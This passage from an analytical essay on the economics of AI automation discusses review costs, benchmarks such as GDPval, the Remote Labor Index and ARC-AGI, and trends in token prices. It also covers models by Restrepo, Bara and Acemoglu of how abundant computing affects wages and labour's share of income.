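| 2.5% | $12.50 | $2.50 | $15.00 |
| 1.25% | $62.50 | $1.25 | $63.75 |

A firm with these costs should stop reducing the AI system's failure rate at 5% and have a person handle the remaining failures. If computing became ten times cheaper, the best failure rate would fall only to 2.5%. The assumption that each halving of the failure rate takes five times the computation is also optimistic. OpenAI's o1 needed 64 times as much computation to remove a third of its errors on olympiad problems.

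Making the system even more reliable can still be worth the cost if it lets the firm stop checking the output. In Anna's case, that would save $30 a letter, far more than the cost of redoing the last few failures. It can also be worth the cost where a single error would be disastrous, as with a drug dose.

There may be cheaper ways to improve reliability than more computation, such as describing the task in a more structured way. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested a coding agent on five software problems at different levels of thinking effort. On one problem, given only the original bug report, the agent succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. With more structured descriptions of the same problem, it succeeded 99.6% of the time. On most of the problems, it nearly always succeeded even at low effort, so paying for more thinking would have made almost no difference.

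### An early estimate for computer vision

Maja Svanberg and colleagues (2024) applied similar reasoning to much of the US economy in *Beyond AI Exposure*. Earlier studies had examined which tasks AI could do. Svanberg and colleagues also examined which of those tasks would be cheaper to automate than to pay people to do, but only for computer vision, the analysis of images. They worked in three steps.

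1. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a system would have to be to do it.
2. They estimated what it would cost to build and maintain a system that accurate, including the cost of collecting images and training a model on them.
3. They compared this with the wages that firms paid for the task.

"Beyond AI Exposure" concludes that the tasks worth automating account for only 23% of the wages paid for work that computer vision could do. In one example, a small bakery employs five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time inspecting ingredients. A perfect system would save about $14,400 a year (5 × $48,000 × 6%), which is less than it would cost to develop and run.

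The obstacle in the bakery is set-up cost. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a firm would need a system built for its own task, and most firms don't do enough of any one visual task to justify that. They noted that companies selling AI as a service could spread the cost over many customers. Developers of general models now do this. A baker can photograph a tray of fruit and ask an existing model about it for a fraction of a cent, although someone still has to take the picture and decide whether to trust the answer. The 23% figure therefore describes the economics of an earlier kind of system, and the costs of running a model and checking its answers now matter more.

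### GDPval and the cost of review

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the rule on office work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared AI models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. The expert's work took 404 minutes on average and cost $361 at median wages. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes and cost $86.

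Patwardhan and colleagues then divided the cost of the human expert by the cost of each method of using a model. A result of 2 means the method costs half as much as the expert, and a result below 1 means it costs more.

| Model | Work judged better than the expert's | Using the model's work unchecked | One attempt, with the expert redoing failures | Repeated attempts until one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
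| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5 needed only about 76 cents of computing per task, yet the whole process cost

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

Making GPT-5 free would have lowered the cost to $306. GPT-4o was cheaper to run than GPT-5, but using it cost more than hiring the expert alone, because reviewing its output cost 24% as much as hiring the expert and it succeeded only 12.5% of the time.

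The figures for repeated attempts assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. This overstates the benefit of retrying if a model always fails at certain tasks, as METR found with GPT-5 on long software tasks. But the figures also leave out what a professional would learn from a bad draft about how to word the next request.

The standard of success was also strict, since the model's work had to be *better* than the expert's. When other professionals reviewed the work that had lost to the expert's, they called only about 29% of GPT-5's work bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest was usable but weaker, and in 23% of cases they preferred the model's version this time. If a firm accepted everything except the bad and catastrophic work, GPT-5 would succeed about 82% of the time, and one attempt with review would cost about $151, less than half the expert's price.

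About 3% of the losing work, or just under 2% of all tasks, was catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues did not include the cost of such mistakes. If reviewers missed one in ten of them, an average loss of about $30,000 per missed mistake would cancel the $54 per task that GPT-5 saved in the one-attempt calculation.

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, but the cost of review limits how much better models alone can save. Even if a model succeeded every time and cost nothing to run, an $86 review would limit the saving to a factor of about four. Cheaper review would raise that limit. OpenAI trained a model to grade the work, and it agreed with human graders 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which human graders agreed with one another. However, OpenAI does not regard it as a full substitute for experts.

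The cost of review also limits the length of tasks on which an agent can save money. If an agent fails at a constant rate and review costs a quarter of what a person would cost for the whole task, the agent has to succeed more than a quarter of the time to save money. It can therefore do so only on tasks shorter than about twice its 50% time horizon, however little it costs to run.

### Whole projects and the Remote Labor Index

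GDPval provides complete instructions and all the necessary files for each task, and it excludes work that depends on talking to other people. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. At work, someone has to supply that context, and their time is part of the cost of using the AI system.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on larger pieces of work. They used 240 projects, including animations, architectural designs and video games, and bought most of them from freelancers who had already completed them for clients. The average project had taken 28.9 hours and cost $633. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version and whether it was at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent of October 2025 passed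 on 2.5% of projects.

At that success rate, the rule allows only about $16 per project (2.5% × $633) for running the agent and checking its work. At the freelancers' average rate, that pays for about 43 minutes of a person's time. A person could identify a corrupted file that quickly, but probably couldn't check a plausible set of building plans.

Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure called autoflation, which is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing all the projects:

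autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheaper successful method for each project ÷ total cost using people)

This measure gives every failed attempt an infinite price, so the calculation always assigns those projects to the human. In effect, it assumes the buyer knows in advance which projects the agent will complete. A real buyer would have to pay for failed attempts and for checking them, so autoflation is the most a buyer could save.

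The gap between the two tests probably has several causes. The projects are longer, they involve more design and video, and an agent has to deliver everything the client ordered. Both sets of published results are also about a year old. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, the organisation tested six models on tasks from its own work for a November 2026 report. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its capabilities index, but none met the standard it expects of an employee. A model that fails that standard on a whole task may still be useful for part of it, but a person still has to be involved.

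### Tokens, capabilities and finished tasks

Claims about how fast AI is getting cheaper range from a few per cent to several hundredfold a year. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers price different things.

Developers charge for their models by the token, and a given model's price hardly changes after its release. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gathered 21,024 posted prices and found that those of existing models fell by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. New models often cost about as much as the weaker models they replace, so Zhu also estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores and calculated how the price changed with capability held constant. On this measure, prices fell by about 40% a year.

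That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. Half of the total fall came in two months of 2025, and prices did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. When Zhu left out six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated annual fall shrank to around 30%. A price index depends on the size of the capability gaps between models as well as their ranking, and benchmarks measure those gaps poorly.

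Other researchers track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score on a test. Epoch AI found that the price per token of the cheapest model reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. But a cheap model that reasons at length can use many more tokens than an expensive one. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) accounted for this by multiplying the price per token by the number of tokens each model used. They found that the cost of reaching a given score on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tests fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. The rate for software engineering was similar, but it was based on so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall.

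The price of a finished task can rise while tokens get cheaper if the task uses more tokens. Suppose an older model charges $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 2,000 tokens, for 2 cents. A newer model charges half as much per token but reasons for 200,000 tokens, so its answer costs $1. The newer model is a bad choice for questions the older one can answer, but it may be worth the money for questions the older one always got wrong.

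The best models have followed this pattern. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model led each test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On a test of graduate-level science, about half of the apparent progress was associated with higher spending. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* explains that harder tasks often need more steps, so a model newly able to do them uses a lot of computation each time. Once a model can do a task, the cost of doing it equally well falls quickly.

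| What researchers price | Change per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from existing models | 7% fall | Zhu |
| Tokens at constant capability, across the market | 40% fall | Zhu |
| The cheapest tokens that reach a fixed test score | 9- to 900-fold fall | Epoch AI |
| The cheapest way to run a test at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold fall | Gundlach and colleagues |
| The cheapest way to reach a fixed level of performance on tasks | 13-fold fall | Epoch AI |
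| Running the model with the best test score | 3- to 18-fold rise | Gundlach and colleagues |

The 13-fold figure, which Epoch AI published in September 2026, is based on the cheapest option among all models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Better chips can explain only a small part of it. Epoch AI estimates separately that the chip performance a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a nearly ninefold annual fall that must come from better software, smaller models and competition.

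Zhu's figures do not refute this, because they describe listed prices across the whole market, while Epoch AI tracks only the best bargains. The August 2026 version of Zhu's paper also reported a result on the price of a completed task, but the November version withdraws it. Nobody had recorded how many tokens each model used each month, so Zhu had applied counts from summer 2026 to earlier months. The revised data cannot show whether the price of a completed task rose or fell.

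None of these measures includes the cost of checking the AI system's work. For an employer, a task is finished only when somebody is willing to rely on the result, and the reviewer's wages don't fall even if computing becomes ten times cheaper.

### How a cost barrier fell on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid of coloured squares. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 became the first model to match typical human scores, but it cost so much to run that the result looked impractical. François Chollet, who created the test, wrote at the time that a person would solve a puzzle for about $5.

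| Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3, high-computation setting | 88% | About $3,000 |
| December 2024 | o3, lower setting | About 75% | About $200 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | About 75% | $0.67 |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The $3,000 figure comes from Gundlach and colleagues. Ghauri (2025), in *Imagine if the price of oil dropped 300-fold in a single year*, took the next two costs from the ARC Prize Foundation's leaderboard. The foundation, which runs the test, also verified the 2026 result. In a little over a year, the price of a strong score fell from 40 times a person's fee to about a tenth of that fee.

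The cost of solving programming problems has fallen similarly. According to *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, matching GPT-4's 2023 score on a set of unusual machine-learning problems once cost about 60 cents per problem. A later open model matched it for about 0.14 cents per problem.

A high price when a model first manages a task is therefore weak evidence that the task will stay expensive. But these puzzles are unusually favourable to AI, because a program can check the answers for free, the instructions are complete, and a wrong answer harms nobody. Checking costs and losses from errors are both zero in the replacement rule, so the running cost was the only barrier. In much office work, checking costs and losses from errors limit the use of AI, and these have fallen more slowly, if at all.

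### Reports of AI bills larger than salaries

In April 2026, several news reports suggested that AI had become more expensive than the people it was supposed to replace. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them* (Landymore, 2026) repeats the remark and describes similar cases. A software engineer in Stockholm said he probably spent more than his salary on Claude. Uber's engineers had already used up the company's AI budget for the year, and the heaviest users elsewhere were running up bills of over $150,000 a month.

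Catanzaro's remark is poor evidence about the cost of replacing workers with AI. Tom's Hardware's *Talent over tokens* points out that his team develops foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. This work takes enormous amounts of computation whoever does it. Nobody could train a neural network by hand, so the team's computing bill doesn't show what it would cost to have AI do the employees' jobs.

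The other reports do concern people who use AI to write software, but they compare a firm's spending on AI with its spending on a person and don't measure what either produces. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said he would be alarmed if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens a year. Although that AI bill is smaller than the salary, it is wasteful unless the tokens add at least half as much useful work as the engineer would do alone. An engineer whose tokens cost twice as much as his salary might be a bargain if he did the work of four people.

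The reports give no such figures, and some of the extra computation may not have been useful. Some engineers compete over how many tokens they use, and Landymore reports that Meta's performance reviews partly reward heavy AI use. Tom's Hardware cites a February study that found no productivity benefit at over 80% of the companies using AI.

Bills of this size are also unusual. In 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of what a developer spends from $6 to $13 per active day, which Tom's Hardware calculates is about $200 a month. That is just over 1% of the pay Nvidia advertises for a senior software engineer. *Our AI agent experience* (Cohen, 2026), an opinion piece by two executives, puts the cost for an office worker who asks 30 questions a day at about $6 a month. It also cites the consulting firm Accenture, which found that fewer than 10% of users and workflows account for most of the bill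 in nearly every case it examined.

Cohen argues that firms should compare the cost of a finished piece of work before and after AI. In his example, an agency quoted $60,000 for a website. Three employees who had never built one made it in three days instead, using a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens. This is closer to the right comparison, but it leaves out nine days of the employees' time, which at $400 a day would cost $3,600, several times as much as the tokens. An agency's quote also includes its profit and perhaps later support. The saving would still be large, but the only evidence that the two websites were equally good comes from people who were judging their own website and were pleased with it.

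The reports show that running costs are no longer always negligible. GPT-5 cost 76 cents per GDPval task, but that covered only a single attempt at well-defined work. An agent that runs all day, rereads its files at every step and retries whatever fails can cost as much as the person supervising it. In that case, the running cost matters as much as the cost of checking in the replacement rule, and an employer needs to know how much of the agent's output anyone would have paid a person to produce.

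## What scarce computing means for the whole economy

The rule for replacing a person takes the price of computing as given. Across a whole economy, that price depends on what else the chips could be used for. People may still do a job that an AI system could do better than anyone, because the same computing earns more elsewhere.

### Comparative advantage

Suppose that in an hour a computer can either prepare 10 tax returns or screen 20 possible drugs. Anna takes one hour to prepare a return and four hours to screen a drug. Clients need eight returns a day, and Anna and the computer each work eight hours.

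| Who prepares the eight returns | Drugs the computer screens | Drugs Anna screens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| The computer, in 48 minutes | 144 | 2 | 146 |

The computer is ten times faster than Anna at tax returns, but Anna should still do them. In the six minutes the computer would need for a return, it could screen two drugs. In the hour Anna needs, she could screen only a quarter of a drug. Economists say she has a *comparative advantage* in tax returns.

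The same arithmetic caps Anna's pay. If screening a drug is worth $30, each return she prepares frees computing worth $60, and no one will pay her more than that. If chips become so plentiful that screening another drug is worth only $3, the cap falls to $6. Comparative advantage means she can still do useful work, but it doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on.

### Restrepo's model

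*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Its two main assumptions are that every kind of work can eventually be done with a finite amount of computing, which is how Restrepo defines AGI, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. This includes physical work, with the energy for the machines counted as part of the computing. The model also assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling both people and computing doubles output.

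For each kind of work,

amount done = human labour + computing used ÷ α

where α is the computing needed to replace one unit of human labour. Restrepo then divides work into two types.

- *Bottleneck work* is essential to growth. Output cannot keep growing unless this work grows too or becomes infinitely valuable. Restrepo's possible examples include producing energy, growing food, logistics and science.
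- *Supplementary work* is not. The economy can grow forever while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays bounded. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

Machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. Suppose tax returns and drug screening are both bottlenecks and the number of computers grows a thousandfold. Anna can still prepare only eight returns a day, so some of the computers have to prepare returns too. She can keep working alongside them, but each return she prepares is now worth exactly the six minutes of computing it saves.

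If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

output = *A* × (total computing + computing needed to replace all workers)

where *A* is the value of what one more unit of computing produces. A worker's wage tends towards *A* times the computing needed to replace that worker in the most computationally demanding work they can do.

At today's prices, a $30,000 H100 that runs for five years costs about 75 cents an hour, including electricity. Its peak speed on 8-bit numbers is 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40% of that peak, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs just under $1 an hour, and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s costs just under $100. But if software that could replace people arrived tomorrow, these prices would rise. Chip owners could charge nearly as much as the replaced workers had earned, until manufacturers built enough chips to bring the price down.

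People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but it will not make them rich. According to Restrepo, so many people are available for this work that their wages are too low to justify using computing instead. Fortune (2026) reported him as claiming that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough, but the paper says only that much of today's work *may* never be automated.

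### What happens to wages and growth

In the simple case, labour's share of income is the computing needed to replace all workers, divided by the sum of that amount and total computing. As total computing grows, the share approaches zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that total computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ FLOP/s. Chips that erase bits at room temperature would need the power output of roughly 100 million suns to reach that rate, based on Forethought's figure for the Landauer limit. But labour's share would become negligible with far less computing.

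Workers' pay need not fall when their share of income shrinks. Restrepo shows that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI, because workers could always form a separate economy without AI and produce what they did before. The argument depends on people and computing being the only scarce resources. If the separate economy had to compete with data centres for land and energy, it might produce less than before. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AGI to expand the supply of such resources too. The result also applies only to total wages, so people with a scarce skill can lose most of their pay when machines acquire it.

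Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident than Restrepo that workers will gain. In their reply, *Discussion*, they point out that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. They add that when machines have taken over the most expert parts of a job, its wages have tended to fall.

How automation affects workers depends on whether chips or software are scarce. If software is ready but chips are scarce, machines take over tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least computing, and wages move smoothly. If chips are plentiful but software is missing, each breakthrough can replace a whole group of workers at once. People who do the last essential tasks that machines can't do earn a premium, which disappears suddenly when a breakthrough automates those tasks.

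An economy also has to divide scarce computing between producing goods and doing research. Restrepo finds that an economy behind the scientific frontier should initially favour research, since better technology makes all other computing more productive. In the long run, output grows faster than computing, but not explosively unless computing itself does. If computing grew 20% a year and the parameter in his formula for how quickly research becomes harder were 2, output would grow 30% a year (20% × (1 + 1/2)).

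### When physical work needs far more computing

Bara adds Moravec's paradox to Restrepo's model, so that physical work takes vastly more computing to automate than cognitive work. People then keep an essential physical task indefinitely under either of two conditions:

- The supply of computing has a ceiling, and replacing the people who do the task would take more than the whole supply (α × human labour > maximum computing).
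- The supply is unlimited, but α is infinite, so no amount of computing can do the task.

In the second case, Bara shows that labour keeps a fixed share of income if production follows a Cobb–Douglas formula, in which each type of work earns a constant share no matter how plentiful the other becomes. For example, if physical work earns half of all income, workers keep that half.

The first condition adds less than it seems to. Labour's share vanishes in Restrepo's model only because computing grows without limit, so any ceiling on computing would leave workers some share of income. The second condition would require a principled limit on what machines can do. People already do physical work with finite energy and brains, which is a reason to doubt that such a limit exists.

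Bara's numerical example also contains a units error. He gives the world's AI computing in 2025 as about 10²² FLOP/s, but the example uses 10²² FLOP per *year*. In the example, cognitive work is automated after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the supply should be about 30 million times larger. With only that corrected, there is enough computing for cognitive work from the start, and enough for physical work after about six years. But the example covers only half a million full-time workers. For the world's labour force of roughly 3.7 billion, automating physical work would take about 50 years at Bara's growth rate of 22% a year. The real supply has been growing much faster, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. At that pace, it would take about nine years.

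### The world's computing in worker-equivalents

Dividing the world's computing capacity by the computing one brain performs gives a rough count of how many workers AI could replace. With Bara's figure of 10²² FLOP/s for the world and Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, the count is ten million.

Newer figures are higher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts 15 million H100-equivalents, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. If the stock tripled in 2025, about 10 million of these arrived that year. Epoch AI reports that yearly additions are growing 2.5-fold per year. At that rate, 25 million more would arrive in 2026, bringing the total to 40 million, or 8 × 10²² FLOP/s, by the end of the year. The dates in the last column assume that additions keep growing at the same rate.

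| FLOP/s to match one person | Workers at 10²² FLOP/s | At 3 × 10²² (start of 2026) | At 8 × 10²² (end of 2026) | Equals the world's 3.7 billion workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion | Early 2026 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10 million | 30 million | 80 million | Early 2031 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100,000 | 300,000 | 800,000 | Early 2036 |

In Restrepo's model, if AGI exists, labour's share of income can be at most about half on these dates, when computing equals the labour force. Assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per worker and the same growth, the maximum would fall to about 10% roughly two and a half years later.

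The 2036 date is not credible as a forecast, because if capital spending on AI grew 70% a year until then, it would exceed the present output of the whole world economy. The 2031 date is more robust. If spending stopped growing after 2026 and only chip performance per dollar improved, at Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year, the computing would still match the labour force around the end of 2034. Electricity is a more serious obstacle. At today's efficiency, that much computing would need about 1,200 gigawatts, nearly as much as all US power plants can generate. If computation per watt kept rising 40% a year, it would need about 230 gigawatts in early 2031.

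According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the count includes chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on, and it doesn't subtract retired chips. The count also assumes that chips run at peak speed. Real systems often reach 20% to 40% of peak, but a chip can also work more than four times as many hours a year as a person, so the lower speed and longer hours roughly cancel.

Memory sharply limits how many different AI workers the world's chips could run. The chips that provide 3 × 10²² FLOP/s hold about 10¹⁸ bytes, enough for only about 1,000 to 10,000 separate brains at one byte per synapse. Because copies can share parameters, these chips could run millions of copies of a few workers much more easily than millions of different ones.

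Existing models offer a check that doesn't depend on the brain. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates what Nvidia's latest chips, about 40% of the world's computing at the end of 2025, could do if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. With the long inputs typical of AI agents, they would produce 500 million tokens a second, enough for about 14 million agents at once at 35 tokens a second each. This is surprisingly close to 12 million, the same 40% share of the table's 30 million worker-equivalents. With short inputs, the chips could run about 570 million conversations.

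But 14 million copies of Kimi K2.6 are not equivalent to 14 million employees. Neither calculation shows whether anyone can write software that does human-level work with that much computing. Without such software, more chips would only let present models do more of what they already do.

### Reasons to expect smaller effects

The economist Daron Acemoglu gives a much lower estimate of AI's effects in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that the gain in productivity is the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving. With 4.6% of tasks affected and a saving of 14.4%,

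4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% over ten years

He regards this as an upper estimate because early studies looked at tasks that are easy to learn. AI may help less with tasks where success depends on context and is hard to measure.

The 4.6% comes from multiplying the share of tasks exposed to AI, about 20%, by the 23% of those that Acemoglu assumes are worth automating within ten years. The 23% is Svanberg and colleagues' estimate for computer vision systems built separately for each firm. If every exposed task were worth automating, the gain would be 2.9%. It could be larger still if AI learned tasks that Acemoglu did not count or led to new products and discoveries. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen finds it plausible that productivity growth will rise by about 0.7 percentage points *a year*, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure.

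Bottlenecks could limit how much even far more capable AI raises output. Suppose half of all work is cognitive and half physical, and AI makes cognitive work a hundred times more plentiful. Under Bara's Cobb–Douglas formula, output rises tenfold. But if every product needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, output can only double, and only if everyone who did cognitive work moves to physical work. The result depends mainly on how easily one kind of work can substitute for the other. Restrepo's model allows for such bottlenecks, but only until machines can do every essential task.

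Thompson and colleagues identify other possible bottlenecks, such as rare earth minerals, that more computing may not relieve. They also doubt that the supply of computing will keep growing. Ordinary processors improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by 4% a year in 2015–2018, and the researchers expect AI chips to meet the same physical limits. If computing costs fall slowly, people may stay cheaper than machines at many tasks, and firms would have little reason to buy the computing needed to replace them.

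### Work that buyers want from a person

Some buyers care who does the work. Computers have played chess better than any person for decades, but people still follow human tournaments. Thompson and colleagues argue that computing cannot replace athletes, because people value sport partly as a human struggle.

Restrepo thinks enough computing can usually overcome such preferences. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a machine matched the best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. In his model, a preference for people only raises α, the computing needed to replace them. This is plausible for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, but not for a footrace, since no amount of computing makes a machine a human runner.

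How much this matters depends on how people spend growing incomes. If they always spent 20% of their income on things that only people can provide, labour's share could not fall far below 20%. Bara reaches a similar result for physical work. Restrepo's model rules out such a floor by assuming that computing can replace every kind of work at some finite cost. Thompson and colleagues note that richer people already spend more of their income on health care, education and entertainment, but it is less clear whether they would still want people to provide these services.

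### Evidence that would separate these views

If the supply of chips limits automation, chips should stay expensive and in heavy use as software improves. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. At the top of its uncertain ranges for supply and demand, supply was still five times demand, and demand would catch up in about 18 months at those growth rates. If that happened, it would show that computing is scarce for the work AI can already do, but not that more computing would let AI do the remaining work.

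National productivity statistics could slowly test Acemoglu's estimate. A gain of 0.07% a year is too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, but a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year should become visible over a decade.

Researchers could use wages to test for bottlenecks. Both Restrepo and his critics expect pay to rise in essential jobs that machines cannot do. They disagree about what happens once machines can do those jobs. Restrepo expects pay to fall towards the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. For physical work, researchers could track how much computing a robot needs to replace an hour of human labour. If that amount keeps falling, Bara's conditions become harder to meet.

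The best measure of demand for human work comes from cases where a machine's service is equally good and buyers know whether they are getting a person or a machine. If they pay more for a person, and spend a growing share of their income on human services as they get richer, labour could keep a substantial share of total income even with unlimited computing.
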